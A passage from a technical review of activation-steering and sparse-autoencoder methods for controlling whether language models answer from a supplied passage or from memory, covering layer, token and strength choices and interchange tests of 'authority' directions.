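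The key-path edit succeeds by adding features without removing any, which seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues' ablation, in which adding alone did worse than no steering. The difference in strength may explain this. SpARE raises a feature in proportion to its average activation before answers of the desired kind, whereas the key-path edit adds close to the largest recorded activation or more. A strong push along a few effective directions may overcome context or memory features, while a weaker push across hundreds of directions may work only if those features are removed first. In the key-path study's early trials, removing features was less effective and harder to control.

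### The drop on Llama-3.1-8B

All three methods do much worse on NQ-Swap with Llama-3.1-8B than with Llama-3-8B. Key path identification falls from 73% to 51%, SpARE from 69% to 49% and STA from 61% to 24%. The two models are closely related, but different teams trained their SAEs, using different activation functions. When the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B with its key features one at a time, the features also had a weaker effect on NQ-Swap than on MacNoise. They conclude that the effectiveness of SAE steering depends on the quality of the SAE.

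That is very plausible in general, and it fits the large reconstruction errors that Varlamov and colleagues measured with dictionaries from the same collection, but it doesn't fully explain the drop. A generally poor dictionary should have hurt the scores on both datasets, yet with the same dictionary on MacNoise, the key-path score for Llama-3.1-8B is only five points below that for Llama-3-8B. Perhaps the dictionary lacks good features for the kinds of conflict in NQ-Swap, or perhaps the questions on which Llama-3.1-8B resists the passage are especially hard. Training two dictionaries on one model and testing both on the same questions would separate the effect of dictionary quality from that of test difficulty.

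### What the selected features do

The key-path study also measured how the features change attention. In Gemma-2-9B, adding the strongest feature in layer 28 made most attention heads in the next important layer attend more to the answer in the passage ("London" in the running example). A feature with high mutual information but little effect on answers raised attention less and lowered it in more heads. Some strong features in earlier layers reduced attention to the answer in the very next layer but increased it in later layers, apparently by activating other features along the way.

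The features in neighbouring layers have directions similar to that of the strongest feature in layer 28. Both this similarity and the features' effect on the answers decrease with distance from that layer. Adding the layer 28 feature's direction in earlier layers worked about as well as adding it in layer 28. Much of the "path" may therefore be a single direction that the SAEs of several layers each learned separately. If so, the result is closer to Minder and colleagues' one-dimensional subspace than the word "path" suggests.

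Varlamov and colleagues gave instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B the output of a tool instead of a passage, and used mutual information to find features that separate following the tool from keeping to memory. In Gemma, they examined the tokens that activate the 80 highest-scoring features of their most effective set. Only five of these features concerned particular entities or facts. The memory side had a clear cluster of 11 features for words that evaluate a claim, such as "incorrect", "evidence" and "definitely". The features on the tool side were mostly about reading and quoting, such as direct quotation and the layout of questions and answers. The researchers describe this as a contrast between a posture of dissent and a posture of copying.

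This is encouraging for controlling which source the model uses, because the features should represent the choice of source and not the answer. It also implies that features can do less to steer the model toward memory. Copying features can direct the model to the word "London" in the prompt, but dissent features only steer it away from that word, and the model still has to retrieve "Paris" on its own.

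In Gemma, steering towards the tool's answer raised the share of answers that followed it from 3% to 28%, on 40 questions where the model had kept its own answer. Steering towards memory at the last token of the prompt never switched more than 5% of answers to the model's own, in either model at any strength. With very strong edits, the models stopped repeating the tool's answer in about a third of cases, but they didn't give their own answer either. Strong edits to the tokens of the tool's output did make Gemma give more of its own answers, but it often attributed them to the tool. For example, it claimed that the tool had returned "Grace Kelly" when it had returned another name.

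These tests were small, with 40 questions in each direction, but a 5% ceiling is far below Zhao and colleagues' result for Gemma on NQ-Swap, where steering raised parametric answers from 26% to 44%. Varlamov and colleagues suggest that one edit can't suppress the tool's output because the model attends to it again at every step of its reply. But the passage in Zhao and colleagues' prompts also remains available at every step, so this alone may not explain the difference. The format of the reply may also matter. Zhao and colleagues' prompts lead straight into the answer, so the edit acts on the state that produces its first token. Varlamov and colleagues ask the model to write "FINAL:" first, which leaves a few unedited steps in which attention can retrieve the tool's answer again. Chat tuning may matter too, since Zhao and colleagues tested only base models.

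### Whether the dictionary is worth its cost

The best-known evidence against SAE steering comes from a different task. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether various methods could make Gemma-2 models work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to unrelated instructions. For each of 500 concepts, a language model rated the replies from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Steering with a difference of means averaged 0.239 and steering with an SAE feature averaged 0.165, far below the 0.894 for a simple prompt. Choosing the feature with labelled examples, instead of relying on its existing description, didn't help (0.157).

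The low AxBench scores are weaker evidence against SpARE than they seem. AxBench uses one feature per concept and usually relies on an automatic description of what that feature means. It attributes the low scores partly to poor descriptions. SpARE and key path identification ignore descriptions and choose features by how the model behaves.

Two later papers argue that better feature selection fixes SAE steering's poor results on AxBench. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that detect something in the input from features that change the output, and find that few do both. To identify the second kind, they amplify a feature after the neutral opening "In my experience," and check whether the words associated with its direction become more likely. Keeping only features that do well on this test gave scores of 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-it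 and 0.470 in layer 31.

The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to Wu and colleagues' published scores. They had already scored 0.293 and 0.387 without the filter, so the filter itself improved steering by a factor of 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. The filter also seems to drop the concepts whose features fail the test, while the scores for other methods cover all 500. The distinction still helps explain source selection, because mutual information depends only on when a feature is active and can easily pick a detector that has no influence on the answer. This particular test wouldn't transfer, because "use the passage" isn't associated with any fixed set of words. The natural substitute is to steer with each feature and count the converted answers, as the key-path researchers do.

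Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature that was active mainly in posts users had tagged "baseball", for example, received that label. They kept the 50 best matches between features and tags, and chose a separate steering strength for each. For several of the sites, steering with these features came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but stayed below prompting. Because they started with the features and looked for concepts that fitted them, their results show that some features steer well, but not that a dictionary will contain a good feature for a concept chosen in advance, which is what source selection requires. Jørgensen and Hansen are cautious about practical use, and describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

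In the most relevant comparison, Liu and colleagues tested SAE methods against an ordinary difference of means on knowledge conflicts, using the same models and scoring. In Llama-2-7B, the difference of means reached a success rate of 63.6% and SpARE's features reached 69.7%, each with a spread of over three points. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference of means reached 60.3% and SpARE's features 59.8%. SpARE's advantage of six points in one model and none in the other is much smaller than Zhao and colleagues' own comparison suggests.

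However, training SAEs takes far more compute than computing a steering vector. Zhao and colleagues had to train their own SAEs for Llama-2-7B, which took about 300 hours on an A100 GPU per layer, or 1,200 hours for the four layers they edit. Anand and colleagues computed their steering vector on the same type of GPU in 13 minutes. If a model already has public SAEs, the remaining work takes little compute. Building the key-path graph for Gemma-2-9B, for example, took 3.9 GPU hours. But that method needs SAEs for many consecutive layers, and the researchers found no suitable set for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

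Training SAEs only to select a source would be hard to justify, because an ordinary vector does about as well in the fairest comparison so far. Where SAEs already exist, the key-path results are a good reason to try them, but those results lack a dense-vector baseline. Adding a difference-of-means vector at the same layers, with its strength tuned on the same questions, would supply one. Gemma-2-9B would be a good model for this experiment because Minder and colleagues have already trained a direction in it. If that direction lies close to the strongest key-path feature, then training an SAE is a longer way to get what a single trained vector already provides.

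## Choosing the layer, the token position and the strength

Every steering method requires a choice of layer, token positions and edit strength. These choices differ across published methods, even for the same model.

| Method | Model | Layers edited | Tokens edited | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained subspace (Minder and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | Last token of the prompt | Component set to 6 or −6 |
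| ContextFocus (Anand and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 of 32 | All tokens after the prompt | 2 |
| Passage vector (Lou and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10 of 32 | Last token of the prompt | Tuned for each direction |
| SpARE (Zhao and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | 13–16 of 32 | Last token of the prompt | 2 |
| SpARE | Gemma-2-9B | 23–25 and 29–31 of 42 | Last token of the prompt | 3 towards context, 1.8 towards memory |

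The strengths aren't comparable between methods, because each strength multiplies a vector of a different length. The layer numbers are comparable to within about one, since some researchers count from 0 and others from 1.

### Choosing a layer

Minder and colleagues search for the layer by copying attention outputs between runs. This gives the most direct evidence of where an instruction takes effect, but it needs a model that already obeys the instruction. Their search also suggests a latest useful layer, because an edit that changes whether the model uses context or memory should come before the context answer arrives. In Llama-3.1-8B, that answer arrives mainly after layer 24.

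Anand and colleagues added the ContextFocus vector at strength 2 to each layer in turn, on 200 held-out NQ-Swap questions, and kept the layer that gave the most answers from the context. That was layer 13 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 11 of 32 in Mistral-7B and layer 32 of 80 in Llama-3.1-70B.

A sweep over layers measures the outcome the researcher wants, but 200 questions are too few to rank neighbouring layers, because a rate near 75% then has a standard error of about 3 points. Using the same strength at every layer also favours the layers which that strength suits. The norms of the steering vector and the residual stream vary by layer, so a strength of 2 may be too weak at one layer and too strong at another.

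A method that takes less compute is to train a classifier at each layer and edit the layer where the classifier is most accurate. When Zhao and colleagues applied SpARE to one layer at a time, the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B gave the most control, and their classifiers for detecting a conflict between context and memory were also most accurate there. But an edit may not change the answer, even at a layer where the conflict is easy to detect.

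Classifier accuracy can also peak in a very late layer. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026), which covers models that reason about images and text, selects the layer where both classifier accuracy and the change in attention activations peak. That layer is 20 of 28 in two models with 7 billion parameters, but 39 of 40 in a model with 11 billion. An edit at layer 39 leaves almost no later layers in which the model could retrieve a different answer.

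Lou and colleagues compare the average last-token activation for the question alone, $\bar h^{q}$, with the average for the passage and question together, $\bar h^{c,q}$. At each layer $\ell$ they compute the cosine similarity

$$s_\ell = \frac{\bar h^{q}_\ell \cdot \bar h^{c,q}_\ell}{\lVert \bar h^{q}_\ell\rVert\,\lVert \bar h^{c,q}_\ell\rVert}$$

and choose the layer with the lowest value, where the passage turns the average activation furthest. They exclude the final layer when the difference there only reflects the answer that the model is about to give. The rule picks layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 in both Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and 21 in Qwen3-8B.

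This method needs only unsteered runs, but it measures everything a passage changes, including prompt length. Lou and colleagues therefore checked it against a full sweep on NQ-Swap. In all four models, layers with lower similarity generally gave stronger steering.

The exact layer may not matter much. In Lou and colleagues' tests on NQ-Swap, their own vector at layer 16 made Gemma-2-9B-IT answer from memory 81% of the time when steered towards memory, and from the context 65% of the time when steered towards the context. The figures for SpARE, which presumably edited its usual layers between 23 and 31, were 77% and 68%. A shift at an early layer stays in the residual stream unless later layers cancel it, so it can still affect whichever layer uses the choice between context and memory.

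The point within the layer where the vector is added can matter more. Lou and colleagues compared adding it after both the attention and feed-forward blocks with adding it between them. They conclude that adding it after both generally works better, but it did better in only four of eight comparisons, worse in three and the same in one. The one large difference was in Gemma, where steering towards memory gave 81% parametric answers when the vector was added after both blocks and 34% when it was added between them.

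*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* gives a reason for methods that edit several layers to stop at the most effective one. An edit affects only its own layer and later ones, so editing the most effective layer alone misses useful changes in earlier layers. Edits to later layers are largely redundant because the effects of editing the most effective layer already reach them.

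### Choosing the tokens

A researcher can compute a vector from activations at one token and add it at another, a distinction that Ye and colleagues make explicit. In ContextFocus, Anand and colleagues read activations at the last token of the prompt and, according to their formula, add the vector only to later tokens. Taken literally, this can't change the first token of the answer, because the model predicts that token from the end of the prompt. But in one of their examples, steering changes the start of a reply from "Kevin Johnson" to "Brian Niccol". Their code therefore probably edits the last token of the prompt as well, and a reimplementation should do the same.

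The edit can also be made at the false answer in the passage. Lou and colleagues compared editing at the last token of the question with editing at the last token of the answer, presumably the one in the passage. The question token worked better in six of eight comparisons. Both exceptions were for steering towards memory, where the answer token raised parametric answers from 57% to 66% in Llama and from 59% to 64% in Mistral.

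Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson studied token positions in much more detail in *To Copy or Not to Copy*. They edited either the subject of the question ("France"), the false answer in the passage ("London", which they call the object) or the last token of the prompt. They used three small instruction-tuned models, Gemma2-2B, OLMo-2-1B and T5Gemma-2B. T5Gemma-2B is an encoder-decoder, which reads the prompt with one network and writes the answer with another.

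To compute their vector, they had GPT-5 mini write short sentences for 27 kinds of relation, such as a person's birthplace or a country's capital, giving 7,642 items in total. Each item has two sentences that contain the same false answer. For Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, the relevant sentence states that it is in the Americas. The irrelevant sentence mentions the Americas as a source of seeds for gardeners. The vector at each layer and position is the difference of means

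$$v = \bar h_{\text{irrelevant}} - \bar h_{\text{relevant}}$$

Adding a positive multiple of $v$ should make the model treat a relevant statement as irrelevant and answer from memory. A negative multiple should make it copy a name that the passage only mentions in passing. The two sentences used to compute $v$ both contain the false answer, so the vector avoids the main confound in ContextFocus.

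The tests used PopQA and EntityQuestions, another set of factual questions about entities. The researchers kept questions that a model could answer correctly without a passage, and for which it could give a false answer when a passage asserted it. To test recall, they used a direct false statement, such as "the capital of France is London", and to test copying, they used a vague one, such as "Official logs include the London entry".

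They tried strengths of 1, 3, 30 and 100 in each direction. Restoring recall required a strength of 30 and worked only at the object token. Edits at the subject token failed, and edits at the last token reduced copying without bringing back the true answer. Restoring recall also sharply raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, which they used to check fluency. Inducing copying required a strength of only 3, worked at all three positions and raised perplexity little. The best layers also differed, and in Gemma2-2B they were layer 6 for recall and layer 12 for copying.

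The table gives the highest exact-match rates for edits at the object token, according to the figure captions. The first number in each cell is for PopQA and the second is for EntityQuestions.

| Model | True answer restored, question first | False answer copied, question first | True answer restored, passage first | False answer copied, passage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66% / 53% | 34% / 38% | 54% / 43% | 3% / 3% |
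| T5Gemma-2B | 74% / 74% | 46% / 39% | 70% / 68% | 21% / 31% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 25% / 36% | 15% / 17% | 52% / 54% | 8% / 10% |

The main text differs from the captions in several places. It gives 42% instead of 53% for recall in Gemma2-2B on EntityQuestions, and 73% instead of 74% for T5Gemma-2B on PopQA. For copying, the text gives nearly the same numbers as the captions (with 54% instead of 46% for T5Gemma-2B on PopQA) but describes them as the rates at which *unsteered* models recall the true answer. The captions are more plausible, because the researchers had already selected questions that each model could answer from memory, so an unsteered recall rate of 15% would be surprisingly low.

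If the captions are right, steering towards copying is "easier" only in the sense that a smaller multiplier, at more positions, produces some effect with little damage to fluency, because restoring recall had the higher success rate in every comparison. With the passage before the question, the usual order in retrieval systems, steering towards copying had a success rate of only 3% in Gemma2-2B.

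### How editing the false answer could restore memory

Farahani and colleagues call the effect at the object token "jamming". They tracked the strongest attention that any head paid to "London" and to "France", and measured how much each feed-forward block promoted the true and false answers. After the edit, attention to the object eventually fell and attention to the subject rose. The most probable answer then changed from the false one to the true one. The feed-forward blocks also contributed slightly more after attention moved to the subject, but the researchers call this effect statistically weak.

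Steering towards copying moved attention to the passage immediately, and feed-forward blocks then promoted the copied name. This agrees with the common view that attention fetches information from the prompt while feed-forward blocks help retrieve facts from the weights. It also explains why restoring recall works best in early layers, since the edit has to reach "London" before attention carries the name to the end of the prompt.

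The captions are also inconsistent about position. According to one, jamming in Gemma2-2B succeeds only at the object, but according to an appendix caption for the same model, dataset and prompt order, it succeeds at every position. The appendix repeats the sentence about every position under nearly every figure of this kind, so it is probably a copying error.

A simpler explanation is that the edit destroys the word. Adding 30 times a vector to the state at "London" may leave a state from which no later layer can extract a city, so the model has nothing to copy and falls back on memory. If so, the direction of $v$ would matter little, and deleting "London" from the prompt would work equally well. The sharp rises in perplexity are consistent with this explanation. Adding a random vector of the same length at the same token would test it. If that restored as many true answers, the edit would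 be erasing the word rather than changing which source the model uses.

### Where the asymmetry could come from

The system prompt may explain why steering towards copying and steering towards recall give different results. It tells the model to copy the shortest exact answer from the context, and to use its own knowledge only if the answer is absent or unclear. Steering towards copying therefore reinforces the instruction, while steering towards recall works against it. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction may shape the boundary between the two behaviours. The passages also differ, since steering towards recall has to overcome a direct false statement, while steering towards copying starts from a vague mention. A fairer test would steer the same prompts in both directions, without the instruction to copy.

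The tenfold difference in strength is also imprecise. The researchers tried nothing between 3 and 30, so recall might have needed a strength of only 5. They also compared different layers, where $v$ can have different lengths. If $v$ has length 2 at layer 6 and length 10 at layer 12, for example, a strength of 30 at layer 6 moves the activation by 60 and a strength of 3 at layer 12 moves it by 30, so the first edit is only twice as large. Reporting the length of each edit relative to the length of the residual-stream activation would allow a proper comparison.

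The vector $v$ may fail to restore recall at the last token because of how it was constructed. It represents whether a passage is relevant, and a model that has already read "London" may need a different signal to answer from memory. Farahani and colleagues suggest that the last token is too late because the model has already accepted the context. That can't be true in general, because Minder and colleagues selected either source at the last token with settings of equal size, and Lou and colleagues raised parametric answers in Gemma-2-9B-IT from 33% to 81% with an edit there. But Varlamov and colleagues could restore memory answers in Gemma only by editing the tokens of a tool's output. The last token works in some cases, and when it fails, editing the tokens of the false answer is a sensible alternative.

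The evidence that control depends on model size is weak. When the question came before the passage, steering worked much worse in OLMo-2-1B than in the two larger models, both toward the context and toward memory, and the researchers suggest that control may emerge with scale. But when the passage came first, steering restored recall in OLMo about as well as in Gemma2-2B on PopQA and better on EntityQuestions. OLMo also comes from a different model family, so comparing this one small model with the larger ones can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

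Zhao and colleagues also found memory to be the harder target with every method they tested, in larger models. But their method, SpARE, uses the same strength in both directions in Llama-3-8B and a larger one towards the context in Gemma-2-9B, which differs from the pattern that Farahani and colleagues found.

The asymmetry often reverses in Lou and colleagues' tests. The table shows how many percentage points their vector added to the requested kind of answer.

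| Model | NQ-Swap, towards memory | NQ-Swap, towards context | MacNoise, towards memory | MacNoise, towards context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.1 | 6.1 | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1 | 19.3 | 3.7 | 12.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 48.1 | 12.8 | 31.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 16.8 | 14.4 | 11.3 | 7.3 |

Only Qwen gained more towards the context than towards memory. The choice of vector doesn't fully explain the reversal from Zhao and colleagues' results, because SpARE shows it too when Lou and colleagues run it. In their test of Llama on NQ-Swap, SpARE added 25 points towards memory and 3 towards the context, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured gains of 21 and 35 in a closely related model. Lou and colleagues tested only questions that the model could answer from memory, which removes one obstacle to recall. They also used instruction-tuned models and gave them no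 worked examples.

How well the model knows the facts probably matters too. In code generation, *That's Deprecated!* reports that steering towards the context works better on a task about knowledge that models are less likely to have seen in training. Recall needs the extra step of retrieving the answer from the weights, but whether that makes recall harder to induce seems to depend on the model and the test.

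### Setting the strength

A stronger edit helps only up to a point. In Anand and colleagues' tests on the single-hop questions of ConFiQA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered from the context 60% of the time at strength 1, 71% at strength 2 and 57% at strength 3.

The drop can be more sudden. Lou and colleagues steered the same model towards the context on MacNoise, with a vector computed from NQ-Swap. At a strength of −1.4 (negative because their vector points towards memory), they obtained 706 valid outputs from 1,047 questions, and 44% of these gave the context answer. At −1.6, only 147 outputs were valid, and 21% of these gave the context answer.

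Scoring only the valid outputs can also lead a researcher to choose too strong an edit. For steering towards memory, the paper selected a strength of 1.6, which gives 72.4% parametric answers among 749 valid outputs. A strength of 1.2 gives 71.1% among 849. If the rates are shares of valid outputs, as they appear to be, the stronger edit produces about 542 parametric answers and the weaker one about 604. Without steering, the model gives about 489. The stronger edit has the higher percentage only because more of its outputs are invalid and left out of the total, so researchers should count every question when choosing a strength.

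The best strength also varies with the dataset. The strengths Lou and colleagues selected for steering towards memory range from 1.6 on MacNoise to 3.0 on CounterFact, another set of altered facts, although they describe choosing them only on NQ-Swap. A strength tuned on one kind of prompt is therefore a starting point for tuning on another.

### An order for making the choices

The layer, token position and strength depend on one another, so it helps to fix the prompt format before tuning them, and to tune on questions that the final test doesn't use.

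1. **Choose the tokens.** Start with the last token of the prompt, which has worked in both directions in several models. If the context answer disappears but the parametric answer doesn't replace it, the edit is suppressing one source without selecting the other. Try the false answer in the passage, at an earlier layer.
2. **Shortlist the layers.** Use cosine similarity or classifier accuracy to find a range, usually around the middle of the network, then steer at several layers in it. Test two or three strengths at each, in both directions. A layer that works while its neighbours fail is probably a chance result, and a best layer near the output suggests that the edit is promoting particular words.
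3. **Tune the strength separately for each direction.** Increase it in small steps, because jumps from 3 to 30 can miss the useful range. If the rates of context and parametric answers both fall, or the number of valid outputs drops, the edit is too strong.
4. **Check the layer again at the chosen strength.** If a different layer now wins by a wide margin, the first comparison favoured layers that happened to suit its strengths, and both settings need another round.

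## Testing whether the unedited model uses the direction

Adding a direction to a model's activations at the right layer and strength can change whether it answers from context or from memory, for example switching its answer from Paris to London. The direction might also predict which source the unedited model will use, because its activations differ along the direction before the two kinds of answer. Neither result shows that the unedited model's own variation along the direction helps determine that choice.

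### Why prediction and steering are not enough

Activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a classifier could read a bracket's nesting depth from the activations of small transformers, even on unfamiliar kinds of sequence. Removing the subspace that the classifier read had almost no effect on the models' behaviour. Similarly, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found in *Decodability is Not Causality* that the SAE features closest to the direction of a truthfulness classifier weren't necessarily the ones that drove behaviour.

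Classifiers can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. In the paper's own demonstration, a classifier predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a network with random weights.

Steering has a different weakness, which is that a large enough push can change an answer by a route the unedited model never takes. Successful steering therefore shows only that later layers respond to the push. Controls partly address this. When Lou and colleagues computed vectors from random splits instead of their real contrast, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave parametric answers to 32% of NQ-Swap questions, close to the unsteered 34%. Their real vector raised that rate by 23 points. But the averages of two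 random groups are nearly equal, so unless Lou and colleagues rescaled the difference, the control vector was also much shorter than the real one.

### The same claim, stated as certain or as rumour

In September 2026, researchers tested whether a model uses such a direction by changing only the stated authority of a false claim, presenting it either as certain or as a rumour. For example, a prompt might state that bananas are blue and then ask for the colour of a banana, with twelve colours as the possible answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct followed the context 90% of the time when the claim was certain and 14% of the time when it was a rumour.

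At each layer, the researchers computed an *authority direction* as the difference between the means of 200 high-authority prompts and 200 low-authority prompts. In all of these prompts, the context agreed with the model's memory. The answer, such as yellow, is the same whether the prompt presents it as certain or as a rumour, so the direction can't simply encode a preference for a false answer over a true one. The researchers tested the direction on 400 pairs of prompts in which context and memory conflicted.

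Adding the direction to the rumour prompts raised context-following from 14% to 76%, and subtracting it from the prompts that presented the claim as certain lowered the rate from 90% to 6%. Because 6% is below the unedited model's 14% for rumours, subtracting the direction had a stronger effect than the change in wording it was supposed to imitate. In a separate run, adding the direction at layer 21 with a strength of 3 multiplied the odds of the context answer over the memory answer by more than a million.

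### Swapping the model's own values

To test whether the model's normal variation along the authority direction affects its answers, the researchers used interchange, swapping the component along that direction between two runs. Minder and colleagues trained their subspace with the same kind of swap. If the component is 2 for the certain version of a prompt and −1 for the rumour version, the certain run gets −1 and the rumour run gets 2, with everything else unchanged. Neither run receives a value more extreme than the wording itself produces. The researchers made the swap at the last token of the prompt in eight layers, from layer 10 to layer 24 in Qwen and Llama. Repeating the swap makes sense because attention can copy information about the words "certain" or "rumour" from the prompt again after any single edit.

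They summarised the effect as *gap closure*. If $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the rates of context-following for certain and rumoured claims, and $r_c'$ and $r_r'$ are the rates after the swap,

$$\text{gap closure} = 1 - \frac{r_c' - r_r'}{r_c - r_r}$$

Qwen's natural gap is 90% − 14% = 76 points. If the swap lowered the first rate to 62% and raised the second to 38%, the gap would shrink to 24 points and the closure would be 1 − 24/76, or 68%. If the two rates traded places, the gap would be −76 points and the closure 200%. A closure of 68% therefore means that the rates moved, on average, about a third of the way to each other's original values.

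| Model | Gap closed | 95% interval | Effect relative to the strongest covariance-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 68% | 61–75% | 18 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56% | 48–64% | 2.9 times |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 30% | 25–37% | 2.2 times |

The controls test whether swapping any direction along which activations vary would have the same effect. To make a *covariance-matched control*, the researchers took the difference between two real activations and removed its component along the authority direction. They swapped this control direction between the same prompts, at the same layers. For a second type of control, they combined the main directions of variation at random, in their natural proportions, again leaving out the authority direction.

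Qwen clearly passes both tests, although the factor of 18 looks too high. On a related index, the authority swap scored 0.35, about 7 times the 0.049 scored by the strongest covariance-matched control. Llama and OLMo pass less convincingly. In Llama, the authority swap had only 1.2 times the effect of the best control of the second type, and in OLMo the separation was marginal. The evidence that authority has its own direction, and that the unedited model uses it, is therefore good for Qwen and much weaker for the other two.

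Authority might occupy more than one dimension, so the researchers also swapped two and four directions at once. These swaps had a larger effect, including on subjects that the researchers had not used to find the directions. But copying more of one run's state into another should make the runs more alike whatever the extra directions represent. The researchers therefore compared the second direction with random mixtures from the same four-dimensional space, and the four directions with sets computed after shuffling the authority labels. The effect of the two-direction swap was 0.095 smaller than that of its control, and the effect of the four-direction swap was 0.021 smaller. The added dimensions affected the answer, but the tests provided no evidence that they did so by representing authority.

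### Whether a swap can mislead

Even a swap of natural values creates an unusual state, because it combines one component from one run with the rest of another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* tested this on a task where GPT-2 Small chooses between two names. Swapping a trained direction inside a feed-forward block reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, although swapping the block's entire activation slightly increased it. When the researchers deleted the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 14%. Swapping a direction trained in the residual stream reduced the preference by 141%, reversing it, and the reduction was still 128% after the same deletion. The researchers argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to misleading results.

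Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the deletion test can reject a direction that the network uses. In a toy network from the original paper, one hidden unit carries the input to the output. If the input is 1 and the researcher swaps in that unit's value from an input of 5, the output correctly becomes 5. If the researcher first deletes the part of the direction that the output weights ignore, the swap raises the output only to 1.8. Wu and colleagues also interpret the feed-forward result as a failure to find any relevant structure, because the swap changed the chosen name in at most 4.2% of cases.

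The authority directions avoid the most serious objections in this dispute because they lie in the residual stream and come from averages rather than from training that rewards a large effect. The matched controls also give some protection, because combining unrelated states should disturb the model along a control direction too.

### Reusing the direction or its values on other questions

The researchers repeated the experiment in Qwen with questions about what objects are made of. They estimated a new direction from 48 objects and tested it on 84 others. When both the direction and the values came from the material questions, the swap closed 57% of the gap. Swapping along the colour direction with values from the material prompts closed only 9%, and the strongest control closed 4%. In the opposite test, on colour questions, the material direction closed 21% of the gap and the colour direction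 closed 74%.

They then kept the material direction and inserted values from the colour task. Because the two directions have different scales, they fitted a straight line that converts a colour component into a material one. With $u_k$ and $u_m$ as the colour and material directions, each of length 1, and $h_k$ as the residual stream from a colour prompt, the edited state is

$$h' = h + \left(a\,u_k^\top h_k + b - u_m^\top h\right)u_m$$

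where $a$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the line. This closed 68% of the gap. The average probability of the context answer fell from 60% to 35% for certain claims and rose from 3% to 17% for rumours. The 68% is not clearly better than the 57% with native values, because the intervals overlap.

Inserting the values without the conversion, or inserting averages instead of values from individual prompts, closed 70% to 77% of the gap. When the researchers broke the match between the values and their authority levels, the edit closed only about 8%. The useful information therefore seems to be little more than whether authority is high or low. It can come from another task, as long as the edit puts it along a direction suited to the current task.

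These results could partly reflect the prompts, which differ between the two tasks. The researchers also tested the colour direction on the same 36 subjects they had used to estimate it, and chose the value-transfer comparisons from 113 measured outcomes after seeing the first closure result. Such weak transfer is compatible with Lou and colleagues' finding that one added vector works on several datasets, because tuning the vector's strength can compensate for a poorly aligned direction.

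The gap between decoding and control is largest for questions about US states and countries. A direction from one set separated high from low authority in the other with an area under the curve of at least 0.995, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But swapping the component along that direction at any single layer changed the rate of context-following by at most 0.014 one way and 0.038 the other.

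This shows that a readable direction can be useless for a particular edit, but it is weak evidence that the model ignores the direction. The state and country swaps edited only one layer, whereas the colour and material experiments edited eight in one run. Repeating the swaps at eight layers would make the comparison fair.

### Deleting the direction

Another test is to remove the direction by setting the component along it to zero. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, did this on trivia questions accompanied by a note endorsing a wrong answer, such as "According to the verified source, the answer is Saturn" when the right answer was Uranus. Removing a direction for source endorsement reduced agreement with the wrong answer by 70 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 78 in GPT-OSS-20B and 64 in OLMo-3.1-32B. Removing a direction for endorsement by the user reduced agreement by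 at most 11 points, even though the two directions had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99.

The source direction came from prompts with a note and prompts without one, so removing it may partly keep information about the note from reaching later layers, instead of making the model trust the note less. Removing the direction had a smaller effect when the false endorsement was in a retrieved document, reducing wrong answers by 23 to 31 points in four model families. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the models could still benefit from a correct source after a similar edit, which would show whether the edit removed only misplaced trust or trust in sources generally.

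In Gemma-4, the authority direction tracks a cue without controlling the model's response to it. The average component along this direction rose with each increase in the strength of the note's wording, but removing the direction only reduced how often the model followed the wrong source from 59% to 56%.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, argue against a shared authority direction. They gave three models medical multiple-choice questions with a hint from a physician naming the wrong answer, and computed how the hint changed the model's activations on each question. Adding a question's own change to a run without the hint reproduced 63% to 82% of the answers that the hint had switched. Adding the average change over all questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random vector.

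They conclude that this rules out simple vector-based remedies, which is too strong. They made the edit at a layer where the hinted answer was already overtaking the right one, so each question's vector probably encoded the hinted letter, and averaging over A, B, C and D would cancel it. In a second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they subtracted the activations for a first-year student's hint from those for a physician's hint naming the same letter. The average difference still had a negligible effect, but this was again a late edit at one layer, apparently with the vector at its natural size. The colour experiments started at an earlier layer and repeated the swap.

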